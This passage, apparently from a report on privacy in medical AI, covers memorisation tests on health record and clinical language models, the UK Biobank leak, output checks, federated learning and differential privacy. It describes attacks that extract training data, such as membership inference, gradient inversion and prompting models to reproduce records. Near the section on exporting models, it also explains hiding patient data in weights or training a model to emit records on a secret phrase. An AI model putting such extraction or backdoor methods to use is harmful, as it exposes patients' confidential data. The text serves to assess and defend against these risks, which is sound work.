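Stibbe and colleagues made the comparison missing from the second test. They trained their model on 228,508 patients and left another 28,560 out of training.

They then chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with a diagnosis of depression. For each patient, they entered the shortest opening stretch of the record that matched nobody else in the training data, so that the prompt identified one person but gave few medical clues, and generated 20 continuations. In the version of the model that predicted best, depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients, so the model was no better at revealing depression in people whose records it had learned from. It also produced the diagnosis in 11% to 12% of continuations for patients who had never had depression, so an attacker who saw the diagnosis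 would have learned very little.

This test could have missed some memorisation. The team stopped each continuation after 1,000 tokens, but for about a third of the training patients with depression, the diagnosis first appears more than 1,000 tokens into the record. A longer prompt might also have revealed more memorisation. When the team entered up to 400 tokens and had the model fill in the next 100, its accuracy was slightly higher for training patients than for others, by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

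Even a gap like that is hard to interpret, because two groups of patients are never quite alike. So the team trained another copy of the model on records with a random label, A or B, added at the end of each patient's history. Security researchers call such a label a canary. Nothing else in the record can predict the label, so a model that has learned only general medical patterns will get it right half the time. If the model does better than that on the patients it was trained on, it must have retained something about those particular patients.

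The team scored the result with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as Shmatko and colleagues did for Delphi-2M. Here it measures the chance that the model favours A more strongly for a random patient with label A than for one with label B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recall scores 1. The model scored 0.549 on its training patients and 0.500 on held-out patients. With so many patients, 0.549 is clearly above chance, so the model had memorised something.

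An attacker who consulted this model about any one patient, such as Joan, would hardly do better than tossing a coin. On average, the model gave the correct label a probability of 50.4%. It put more than 55% on the correct label for 30,529 training patients, but more than 55% on the wrong label for 22,311. It put more than 75% on a label for only two patients, and one of those labels was wrong.

Because a test that finds almost no memorization may just be a bad test, Stibbe and colleagues also ran theirs on a model that was bound to have memorized its training data. They trained it on only 1,000 patients until it was severely overfitted, meaning that it fit those patients at the expense of predicting anyone else. It recovered their labels almost perfectly, with an AUROC that rounds to 1.000. Given enough of a training patient's record, it could also reproduce the next stretch almost without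 error. On held-out patients its AUROC was 0.500, which is no better than chance, although it was highly confident about most of them. High confidence is therefore evidence of memorization only if the answers are also correct more often than chance.

The planted labels are good evidence that this model memorised weakly, but they don't measure how easily someone could extract a real diagnosis. Each label appeared only once, at the end of the record, whereas a hospital may code a chronic illness at every visit, and the model might memorise a repeated diagnosis more strongly. The model was also small by current standards, with 49.5 million parameters.

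### What an average can hide

As Stibbe and colleagues point out in their paper on synthetic records, a result near chance shows only that an attack does badly on average. The attack may still identify a few patients reliably. For example, if an attacker can recognise ten of 10,000 patients as training patients almost every time but has to guess about the rest, the score might be 0.99 for those ten and 0.5 for everyone else. The average would be 0.5005, which an auditor would interpret as guessing.

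Knolle and colleagues measured this risk for each patient in seven medical datasets, which included X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and emergency records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models to make a diagnosis or a similar prediction. They trained each model on a random half of the patients, so each patient's data was used to train about 100 of them. If the models trained on a patient's record are consistently more confident about it than the other models are, an attacker can use that confidence to tell whether the record was in the training data.

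In every dataset, the attack worked far better on a small group of patients than on everyone else, while its average success stayed close to guessing. Knolle told Physics World, in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, that "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning." In a set of skin photographs, the share of patients for whom the attack was nearly perfect rose with model size, from zero for the smallest model to one in ten for a very large one.

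These scores show how much a model's behaviour depends on one record, but a real attacker would not have 200 specially trained models to compare. Knolle and colleagues therefore also tried a more realistic attack on two published chest X-ray models, using one other public model for comparison. The attacks scored 0.61 and 0.65 overall. However, the training images came from one hospital and the comparison images from another, so part of the attacks' success may reflect differences between the hospitals.

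The attacker also needs to have some of the patient's record already, although for a few patients in the emergency dataset, basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs were enough. The models in this study sort patients into categories, and nobody has yet done the same patient-by-patient audit on a large health record model that generates whole histories. The planted-label study comes closest because it reported the number of patients with extreme scores, which was practically zero, as well as the average score.

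### Language models trained on hospital notes

Memorisation is much easier to find in language models trained on medical text. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, entered the first 50 tokens of a training document and let the model continue. (In a language model, a token is a word or part of one.) They counted the document as memorised if the continuation contained at least 30 tokens in a row that matched the original, which is roughly a long sentence. They compared each model with a general-purpose model that had not had the same medical training:

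| Medical training | Model | Memorised | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further general training on hospital notes (MIMIC-III) | Me-LLaMA 13B | 15.3% | 0.1% |
| Further general training on clinical guidelines | Meditron 7B | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| Further general training on research articles | Meditron 7B | 0.25% | 0.18% |
| Fine-tuning on medical exam questions | Med-Llama-3 8B | 4.2% | 3.1% |
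| Fine-tuning on Yale patient records | Med-Llama-3 8B | 4.6% | 0.0% |

Further general training teaches the model to predict the next token across a large collection of documents. Fine-tuning trains it on a specific task, which in the Yale case was suggesting diagnoses from a description of the patient's illness and laboratory results. The figures come from different models and documents, so they don't prove that one method is worse than the other. The comparison within each row is more reliable, although Me-LLaMA was also about twice the size of the model it was compared with.

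For the exam questions, the result depended on how memorization was measured. Fine-tuning seems to have made little difference when the measure was exact wording. But when Li and colleagues deleted one of the multiple-choice answers and asked for another option, the fine-tuned model supplied the deleted answer 15% of the time, compared with 6% for the comparison model.

The rates on the Yale records rise steeply with longer prompts. Given 500 tokens, the fine-tuned model reproduced a matching passage for 30.5% of the records. Before fine-tuning, the same model did so for 8.8%, although it had not been trained on these records. Those matches presumably occurred because hospital notes are full of stock phrases. The difference of about 22 points is therefore a fairer measure of memorisation than the 30.5%.

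In the Yale experiment, Li and colleagues also searched the output of another fine-tuned model, based on Llama 3, for identifiers they had deliberately left in the 10,000 training records. They found 3,192 identifying details that matched the original records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. These are counts of details, not patients, and the names include those of doctors. Some of the ages may also have been lucky guesses. But the model could hardly have produced hundreds of correct names from general medical knowledge.

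Removing the names before training would have prevented much, but not all, of this. In 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the originals, reviewers found 30 identifying details that the automatic detector had missed. They also found 98 details that standard detectors are not designed to find, including histories of alcohol or drug abuse and remarks about patients' families.

Later training does not reliably remove what a model has memorised. After Meditron was fine-tuned on exam questions, most of the guideline passages it could reproduce word for word were the same as before, with an overlap of 72% for short prompts and 87% for long ones. A hospital that adapts somebody else's model to its own task may therefore also acquire fragments of that model's training data.

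Several factors probably explain why the traces in Stibbe and colleagues' model were fainter than those in the language models. The language models have billions of adjustable numbers, compared with 49.5 million in Stibbe's, and free text contains many more unusual sequences than a list of 4,509 codes. The researchers also measured different things, so nobody can yet say how much each factor contributes.

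### Who is most exposed

Patients with unusual records face the greatest risk. A model can predict a typical case of pneumonia from thousands of others, but it may have to retain something about a very unusual case to predict it correctly. Knolle and colleagues looked at the 1% of records most exposed to membership inference. In the emergency dataset, patients with cancer appeared among these records 18% more often than in the data as a whole, Black patients 31% more often, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, 126% more often. Among mammograms, images with a finding suspicious for cancer were almost thirteen times as common in the exposed group. Small groups were generally over-represented, although the link with group size was weak to moderate.

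Patients with rare illnesses are at greater risk from an attacker who already has a particular patient in mind than from one without a target. The model that Tonekaboni and colleagues tested seldom generated rare codes, so someone who simply let it run would be unlikely to come across them.

Repetition in the training data adds to the risk. Developers often delete exact duplicates, but Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that this leaves near-duplicates in place, and that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. They studied general language models, but the finding probably matters for hospital records too, because a patient with a long illness may have dozens of notes that repeat the same history with small changes.

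Small datasets are riskier because each patient has more influence on the trained model. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that models built from small hospital cohorts often memorise heavily. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) reports that image generators copy patients' scans less when the dataset is larger or the model is smaller, and more when they are overtrained. Stibbe and colleagues' overfitted model was trained on very few patients and for far too long, so it can't show which problem did more harm.

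Avoiding overfitting helps, but it is not enough. Li and colleagues tracked their model through ten passes over the Yale records. Memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, but the model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh, so stopping before that rise would have meant giving up some accuracy. Knolle and colleagues also took care to prevent overfitting but still found highly exposed patients. In their experiments, differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on any one record's influence, reduced the risk.

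### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack shows only that one method failed on one model. Someone with a better method may succeed later, and once a developer has published a model for download, nobody can recall the copies. Downloading also gives an attacker the model's internal numbers, which none of the four main studies described above tried to exploit. Li and colleagues used ordinary prompts throughout and say they did not look for the worst case.

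A model can also leak patient information without an attacker. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that buys a writing assistant from an outside company. The assistant was trained partly on old discharge summaries with the names left in. When a doctor starts a line about a follow-up appointment, the assistant completes it with another patient's name and phone number. The Yale results make this scenario plausible.

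The same paper sensibly suggests judging such risks by comparing what a person must already know with what the model then reveals. Someone who needs 50 codes from Joan's record to learn a 51st has probably got into her record already. But an insurer may hold those codes lawfully, and someone whose ordinary prompt brings up a stranger's scan needs no inside knowledge. As with de-identified records, breaking into a hospital's computers is often easier than getting records out of a model.

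Planted labels are the clearest test so far of whether a health record model has memorised patients' records, but developers have to add them before training starts, so testing a finished model such as Comet or Delphi-2M this way would require retraining it.

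## Can approved researchers be stopped from taking the data away?

A hospital can prevent most bulk copying of its records if researchers have to work on a computer system that it controls and someone inspects every file they take out. UK Biobank had the controlled system but not the inspection, and in April 2026 sellers advertised its participants' records on a Chinese shopping website. Inspection works well for tables of results but much less well for trained AI models, because nobody can tell by reading a model whether it contains patients' records.

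### Three ways of giving access

The simplest way to share data is to let researchers download it. Suppose a university wants to study heart failure using records from Joan Pickett's hospital. The university signs a contract promising to keep the data secure, use it only for the approved study and delete it afterwards. The hospital then sends the files. Researchers like this because they can use their own software and powerful computers. But the hospital can't see what happens to the copy. If a student puts it on a memory stick, the hospital will probably never find out, and it can only enforce the contract against breaches it discovers.

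In a secure data environment, the files stay where they are and researchers log in to analyse them. Genomics England's *privacy notice* describes the company's environment, which holds patients' genomes, as "a reading library not a lending library". The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *TRE Green Paper* recommended this approach to answer public concern about health data. In *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022), the British government repeated its commitment to make the approach the default for NHS records in England.

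Researchers still have to take something out to publish their findings. The operators of some secure environments trust them to take only their results. Others add an output check, or airlock, which holds each file until a person or a program has inspected it.

Luc Rocher, who led the study of unique records in Massachusetts, recommends going further in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*. Rocher favours platforms such as OpenSAFELY, to which researchers send their code so that it runs where the records are. Rocher argues that this makes their work easier to trace and lets the data stay within the NHS.

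### The Five Safes

British data holders often describe their safeguards using the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics first published in 2003 with only four. It covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. UK Biobank followed it while researchers were still downloading data. So does Our Future Health, another British research project with volunteers, as it explains in Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*. They put it into practice differently:

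| | UK Biobank in its download years | Our Future Health |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Staff de-identify the records | Staff de-identify the records |
| Safe projects | Health research in the public interest | An independent board reviews every project |
| Safe people | Staff vet researchers | Staff vet researchers, their organisations and their countries |
| Safe settings | A contract requires the institution to keep the data secure | Researchers work only in secure computing environments |
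| Safe outputs | Staff review publications | An airlock |

The last two rows matter most here. Reviewing a journal article cannot show whether its author has copied the data or lent it to a friend. So a patient learns little from hearing that a project follows the Five Safes until the project explains how it does so.

UK Biobank's oversight committee points out that the software behind today's secure environments did not exist in 2012, when researchers first got access. This is a fair defence of the original decision to allow downloads, but a weaker defence of continuing to allow them after 2021, when UK Biobank had a platform open to all its researchers.

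### How an output check works

When a researcher finishes an analysis and asks to export a table, the system moves the file to a holding area. A checker looks for patient-level data, such as a row for each person, and for counts so small that they might identify someone. The checker then releases the table if it is safe or returns it to the researcher for changes.

UK Biobank's rules for published results show what changes a checker might ask for. Researchers should merge sparse categories, round counts to a multiple of at least five and leave out very small numbers. They also have to recalculate the totals. Suppose a table gives 43 women with heart failure and alcohol dependence, 12 in their sixties and 29 in their seventies, and leaves the figure for the eighties blank. Anyone can subtract 12 and 29 from 43 and find that the missing number is 2. Changing the total to 41 means the subtraction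 no longer reveals it.

Checking one table by hand is easy, but checking thousands takes a lot of work. UK Biobank estimated that manual checking would require more than 80 full-time staff. It decided to buy an automated checker with an AI "decision engine" that would leave fewer files for people to inspect. The aims stated in its tender, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner*, include reducing both deliberate and accidental breaches.

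Automation doesn't remove the need for staff. If one file in 10,000 contains patients' records, and the program wrongly flags 2% of the harmless files, it will raise about 200 false alarms for every real one. Staff then have to examine every flagged file carefully, knowing that nearly all of them are harmless.

### How UK Biobank came to have a gap

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, each team downloaded the data it needed for a particular question. From about 2016, teams could also get broader datasets to explore, and applications from abroad rose sharply. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded data.

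Whole genome sequences for 500,000 people were too large to send out, so in 2020 UK Biobank began building its online platform, the Research Analysis Platform, with £20 million from the medical charity Wellcome. It opened to all researchers in September 2021. They could not download the sequences, but they could still download most other data.

In mid-2024, UK Biobank made the platform the default for everyone and marked its data files as non-downloadable. The mark applied only to the original files, so a researcher could open one, copy the columns into a new file, and download that as a "result". The rules forbade this, and compulsory training reminded people of them, but nobody inspected the files.

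UK Biobank knew that its platform had no output check. In 2025, it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would not go on the platform until a check was in place, but the other health data stayed there. UK Biobank had already identified the loss or exposure of data as its greatest strategic risk. It chose to wait for the automated checker, due in 2027, rather than hire people to check by hand in the meantime.

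### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. UK Biobank pays a company to watch the internet for its data, but had received no alert. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone can download for free, but three seemed to offer participants' records.

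UK Biobank gives participants different codes in each project, so it can trace a leaked table to its source project. The most alarming listing offered tables on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as buyers, obtained screenshots and traced the participant codes to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. According to the project's lead researcher, a postgraduate who was not registered on it admitted to using a colleague's login and exporting the data. The screenshots showed only part of the data, so they don't prove that the seller had records on everyone.

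Another listing contained a limited set of health outcomes, and an outside company obtained an extract of the data. Staff traced the data to Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher said that a temporary employee, also unregistered, had gained access through a registered researcher's account. The hospital inspected the storage devices this person had used and reported finding no other UK Biobank data.

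In the remaining case, a listing for computer code that extracts protein measurements included a screenshot showing participant codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The lead researcher there contacted the seller and obtained a dataset, but it matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank cannot explain how the Beijing codes got into the listing, and does not identify in its report who exported the data. It still banned Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and a partner hospital, and says it may reconsider when the investigation ends.

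UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the data on the platform and exported it as if it were a result. This belief is based largely on the hospitals' own accounts, which UK Biobank could not verify. Staff have begun reviewing the platform's activity logs back to mid-2024, but the logs may be incomplete. The sellers' motives are unknown. On 25 April, another anonymous message accused a Chinese training company, MUMDATA, of using participants' data without permission. Staff traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University, but they could not match the sample dataset they were sent to any project.

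UK Biobank also believes that nobody bought the data, but Xianyu carried only the advertisements, and sellers delivered files by other means, such as cloud storage. The outside company and the Beijing researcher both got participants' data after approaching sellers, and others may have too.

Vetting researchers could not have prevented the two cases that UK Biobank can explain, because the people who took the data had never applied for access and were using the accounts of people who had. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue that oversight has to continue after a project is approved and that institutions should be accountable for where the data goes. That seems right, but logs and penalties mostly take effect after the data has been taken. An output check is the safeguard that could have stopped these exports, regardless of who was logged in.

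But the committee overstates the protection when it says that, with a check in place, such an incident "should no longer be possible". A checker may miss records disguised as results, and cannot stop someone from photographing a screen. Photographing 500,000 records would take a very long time, though, so the check would still prevent the worst leaks.

### Copies already outside

UK Biobank had already given many researchers a copy of the data, so they did not need to smuggle it out. Journals commonly require authors to publish their computer code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data along with their code to public websites such as GitHub. The Guardian reported this on 14 March 2026, a month before the Xianyu listings came to light. UK Biobank replied that the researchers had acted unintentionally.

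Rocher told the Science Media Centre that such data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year. He also said the Guardian had shown that two facts could be enough to pick out a participant. UK Biobank says the participant in that test cooperated.

Researchers who can work only on the platform have no data file to upload by mistake. But about 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before August 2024, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it. About 200 others have exemptions from the newer rule. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects were still allowed to keep their copies, with the last permission ending in April 2027.

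The contract lets UK Biobank audit these institutions, and the committee wants it to start with the riskiest. An audit can show that a university has deleted the data from its own computers, but it can't recover a file that a stranger copied from GitHub.

### Bans, letters and a closed platform

UK Biobank shut the platform to all researchers on 23 April, at the government's request, and stopped the analyses that were running. Alibaba removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. UK Biobank banned the individuals it held responsible, along with their institutions.

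It then wrote to about 425,000 participants. The emails took until 1 May to go out and the letters until 7 May, so a lot of people learned of the leak from the news. The committee found that this delay upset participants more than anything else. By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw.

The board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations. UK Biobank is to remove downloaded copies and block further downloads of participants' records. It is also to report incidents to a board committee within 24 hours, be able to contact every participant on the same day, and set up its own security team. It is to commission an outside security review and research on re-identification, re-examine how it approves and monitors researchers, and decide again how much risk it will accept.

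The report was less independent than the geneticist Ewan Birney said. Three of the committee's five members had chaired UK Biobank's own committees, including those for risk and access, and the other two had sat on its information governance committee. They brought in an outside risk expert and were frank about slow communication. But they didn't address whether UK Biobank should have hired people to check files in 2024, and the decision not to do so left the gap open.

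Reopening has taken much longer than UK Biobank expected. In April, it told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. Over the summer its chief executive, Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a gradual return from September. Researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not download any results. A manual output check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. (The June report's detailed timetable puts the automated check in the second quarter.)

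According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, before the platform could re-open, outside experts had to vouch for its security, and the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied with it. Institutions also had to be up to date with their training, reports and deletions. In mid-September, researchers were still asking when they could use the platform again.

On 22 October, Collins wrote that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. Caixin reported this on 13 November in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about "the dataset reopening" and its stages. So in early December, after more than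 seven months, the return seems to be close or just beginning.

### Were the lost months worth it?

UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers about the closure, and some replied that they would miss deadlines for theses, conferences and funded projects. Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre in June that "work has ground to a halt". As partial compensation, researchers receive six extra months for their projects, and Collins, in *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, promised not to charge them for storage while the platform was shut.

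Scientists have published more than 18,000 papers using UK Biobank's data. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on its access committee, argues that restricting responsible access delays discoveries that would help patients, and that people rarely see this harm. Nobody has measured how much this closure has delayed such discoveries. Its benefit is just as hard to measure, because nobody is known to have been harmed through the leaked data.

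Some protection was clearly necessary, because without an output check anyone with a login could have done the same thing again the next day. Blocking all downloads would have prevented this while letting researchers continue their analyses, and UK Biobank later planned this as the first stage of reopening. Setting it up may have taken some weeks. It is harder to see why it should have taken more than six months, although some of the delay came from new controls on uploads and from approvals that UK Biobank could not grant itself. The closure also did nothing about the copies that researchers had already downloaded, and it most affected those who had moved to the safer system.

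Checking by hand from the start would probably have taken less working time than the closure used up. If each of those 28,582 researchers lost just one week of work to the closure, that is about 600 working years. Eighty checkers, employed from August 2024 until the leak, would have worked about 130 years. This is a rough comparison made with hindsight, and manual checks would also have caused delays. But UK Biobank would have had to pay the checkers, whereas researchers and their funders bear most of the losses from the closure.

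Imaging research is the hardest case. Thomas says that developing new ways to analyse scans can take months of computing that the platform can't handle, and that without exemptions this work will stop. She declares an interest, but her objection is still serious for AI, which relies on the same sort of computing. UK Biobank can add computing power to the platform, or let researchers take some scans off it and accept the risk.

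### The 2026 guidance on genomic data

*Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which the Department of Health and Social Care published in July, sets out what the British government expects of the organisations it funds to hold people's genomic data. It covers how they should decide who gets access, which existing rules on computer and staff security apply, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. The Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethical review of health research, says in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) that the guidance relies on secure data environments, controls on international access, and security measures based on the Five Safes. The authority called the guidance timely after the events at UK Biobank.

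Extra protection for whole genome sequences would have done little to prevent the Xianyu listings. Researchers could never download those sequences from UK Biobank, and the data it traced from the listings was tables of other information.

The part about foreign applicants may change more. UK Biobank's participants agreed to let researchers around the world use their data on equal terms. But UK Biobank had to rely on the Chinese hospitals' account of what had happened, which is a reason to be more careful with distant institutions. Genomics England already admits researchers only from countries that meet certain conditions. However, a researcher in Britain can share a password or upload the wrong folder just as easily.

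### When the output is a model

A team that trains an AI model in a secure environment usually wants to take the model out, but models are hard to check before release. A checker can easily see that a table has one row per patient. A model made of 13 billion numbers fills 26 gigabytes at two bytes each, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers whether the model would reproduce Joan's discharge letter.

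UK Biobank's oversight committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model to reproduce the participant data it was trained on. The committee gives no measurements, and experiments so far don't support a claim that strong for models trained on coded medical histories. Language models trained on hospital notes leak more of their training data, but UK Biobank doesn't release unedited notes.

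Before releasing a model, the staff of a secure environment can ask what type it is. Some simple models work by storing the training records and looking up the ones most similar to a new patient. Exporting such a model would also export the records, so staff should refuse the request without testing the model further.

For other models, staff can run the attacks that an outsider might try, and check the results for unusual patients as well as the average. Staff in a secure environment are well placed to do this because they have the records and can find out which ones the team used. They can also require the team to plant random labels in the records before training.

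These tests have limits. The patient-by-patient audit by Knolle and colleagues needed 200 models for each dataset, which isn't feasible when training one model takes weeks. Someone also has to choose a pass mark. If a model recalls planted labels slightly better than chance, staff can't judge from the score alone whether that is too much.

The tests would also miss a researcher who hides data on purpose. A hundred coded facts about each of 500,000 people, at one byte per fact, take up 50 megabytes. A researcher could store this in a model made up of 13 billion numbers by changing the last binary digit of about 3% of them, probably with little effect on the model's predictions. The simulated attacks rely on those predictions, so they would not detect the hidden data. Staff could erase it by rounding every number slightly, but a more skilled researcher might train the model to output records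 in response to a secret phrase. It would be safer for staff to read the team's code and run the training themselves, if they have the time and expertise.

The alternative is to keep the model inside the environment, where approved researchers could use it as they use the records. Outsiders could send in a patient's details and get back a prediction, while staff limit the number of requests and log who makes them. Without the file, outsiders couldn't extract hidden digits from it or examine its internal numbers. Attacks that rely on ordinary prompts would still be possible, but staff could watch for them and switch the model off, which they can't do once people have downloaded it.

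Keeping the model inside the environment makes it less useful. A hospital that wanted to estimate Joan's risk of a stroke would have to send her current record to the environment, which would be a new disclosure of confidential information. It also makes independent testing harder. If Delphi-2M could not leave Britain and the Danish records could not leave Denmark, Shmatko and colleagues could not have tested the model on those records.

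One compromise is to release models under the same contract as the records, as the MIMIC-IV team asks, but the data holder would again be relying on a promise it can't check. A second is to send the model directly from one secure environment to another, so that researchers in Denmark could run it on Danish records without being able to copy the model or the records. Staff at both environments would have to agree on the tests a model must pass before it is sent, and the Danish environment would need its own output check.

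## Can AI be trained and tested without pooling real records?

Developers can train and test AI on several hospitals' records without gathering them in one place. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its records and shares only models. Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one patient. Synthetic data replaces real records with artificial ones. Each technique reduces the risk to patients, but hospitals still share something calculated from real records, which may reveal more than they intended.

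### One round of federated learning

Suppose Joan Pickett's hospital and two others want to train a health record model together. They first agree on how to code their records, because a model can't learn much from blood results that each hospital labels differently. A central server then sends every hospital the same untrained model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and sends back the adjusted numbers that make up the model.

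The server averages the three versions, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends out the result as the starting point for the next round. If one of the model's numbers is 0.2 at a hospital with 1,000 patients and 0.6 at a hospital with 3,000, their weighted average is 0.5.

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tried this on 122,251 intensive care stays from three American health systems. One was Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. The models estimated each patient's risk of 12 events after the first day, such as dying or needing a ventilator. The table shows the average AUROC after ten rounds, where guessing would score 0.5:

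| Patients tested | Trained on that system's records alone | Federated | Trained on pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Northwestern Medicine | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.808 |

Federated training came close to pooling, but it did no better than training at each health system alone. Even pooling added only 0.01 to 0.02 over local training. A large hospital may therefore gain little by joining such a project. Small hospitals have more to gain, because a model trained at the other two systems usually beat a local one until the hospital had about 3,000 records of its own.

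The team had all the records in one place to make the comparison, so their results concern accuracy, not confidentiality. They note that most published studies of federated learning in healthcare are simulations within one institution. For example, *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025) treated five care units of the Boston hospital as separate hospitals. The best federated method scored 0.897 at predicting deaths, compared with 0.929 for pooled training. Its scores in individual units ranged from 0.809 to 0.902, and were lowest in the smallest and most unusual units because the largest unit dominated the average.

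### What a model update can give away

A model update is the change that training makes to a model's numbers. Because a hospital calculates the update from patients' records, someone who sees it can sometimes infer information about those records.

A very simple model might predict how long a patient will stay in hospital by multiplying the patient's age by one number, multiplying a blood result by another, and adding a constant. After each prediction, training changes the constant in proportion to the error, and the number for age in proportion to the error times the age. If an update based on Joan alone changes the number for age by 1.34 and the constant by 0.02, anyone who sees it can divide the first change by the second and learn that she is 67.

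When an update covers many patients, the division gives only a blend of their ages. Attackers therefore use gradient inversion. They make up a record, calculate the update it would cause, and keep altering the record until its update matches the real one. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers first did this for single training examples and have since extended it to large batches and to text. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) addresses the same threat to medical images.

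How much this matters in a real hospital network is uncertain. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) points to a gap between the risk under controlled conditions and the risk in realistic use. In Burkhart and colleagues' experiment, each health system trained on about 1,500 to 4,600 stays before sending an update, which should make it much harder to isolate one patient's data. But Burkhart's team did not test for leakage, and other researchers have recovered data from updates that combined several passes over the records.

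Hospitals can also use secure aggregation to hide their individual updates from the server. For example, two hospitals can agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks meaningless to the server, but their sum is correct. With only two hospitals, however, either can subtract its own update from the sum to obtain the other's. Secure aggregation also doesn't prevent the model from memorising patient data. For that reason, *HIV-PrivFed*, a paper on predicting who is at risk of HIV, argues that hospitals should not treat keeping records local as a guarantee of confidentiality.

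### Sending a finished model to be tested

In federated evaluation, a developer sends a finished model to a hospital. The hospital runs it on its own patients' records, compares the predictions with the patients' actual outcomes, and sends back only the scores. This is safer than federated training because the model can't memorise patients it is only tested on, and the hospital has no model updates to send. It also shows whether the model works on the hospital's own patients, which matters more to the hospital.

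The scores can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. Suppose a hospital reports 150 correct predictions for 200 patients, then adds Joan to the test and reports 151 for 201. The developer now knows that the model was right about her, and can work out her diagnosis if it also knows what the model predicted. The hospital can prevent this by keeping the test group fixed, limiting the number of tests and withholding scores for very small groups.

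A developer who can't see the records has trouble telling why a model did badly. The model may be poor, or the hospital may record illnesses differently. The hospital also has to trust that the developer's software only makes predictions, so it should run the software on a computer with no outside connection and check the file of scores before releasing it.

### What differential privacy guarantees

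Differential privacy deals with what a result reveals, whether the records were in one place or several. It compares what could happen if Joan's record were in the data with what could happen if it weren't. A procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

M is a procedure that involves randomness, such as training a model with random noise. D is a dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one record added or removed. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that give Joan more than a 50% chance of alcohol dependence. Pr means "the probability that".

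The number e is about 2.718. The parameter ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how far the two probabilities can differ, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The term δ (delta) allows a small exception to that limit. Since either dataset can be D, the limit applies in both directions.

Suppose δ is 0 and an attacker thinks Joan's record is equally likely to be in the data or not. Any result the attacker sees is at most e^ε times as likely with her record as without it. The attacker's odds that her record is in the data can therefore rise from even to at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That maximum is 73% if ε is 1 and 99.97% if ε is 8.

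These are upper limits, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies and found that the noise often reduced the success of membership inference even at moderate values of ε. But a hospital that chooses an ε of 8 is relying on such experiments, because the formula alone would allow an attacker to be almost certain whether a patient's record was in the training data.

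Mohammadi and colleagues recommend a δ of at most 1 divided by the number of records, but this limit is loose, and a careful hospital would choose a much smaller δ. Under the recommended limit, a hospital with 100,000 patients could pick one at random, publish that patient's whole record, and still satisfy the formula with an ε of 0 and a δ of 1 in 100,000.

*Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (Rahimian, Panny and Joshi, 2026) expresses the guarantee in dollars. In its example, a patient considering a clinical trial has a heart condition that raises the risk of a stroke by 2 percentage points over the general population's 0.01%. An insurer that learned of the condition would charge $600 more. If the trial's results satisfy the formula with an ε of 1, they can raise the insurer's estimate of this patient's risk by at most 0.017 percentage points, which would add about $5 to the charge.

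The limit covers only what the patient's own participation reveals. If the trial shows that the condition causes strokes, an insurer that already knows the patient has it can raise the patient's premium whether or not the patient took part.

### What the noise costs

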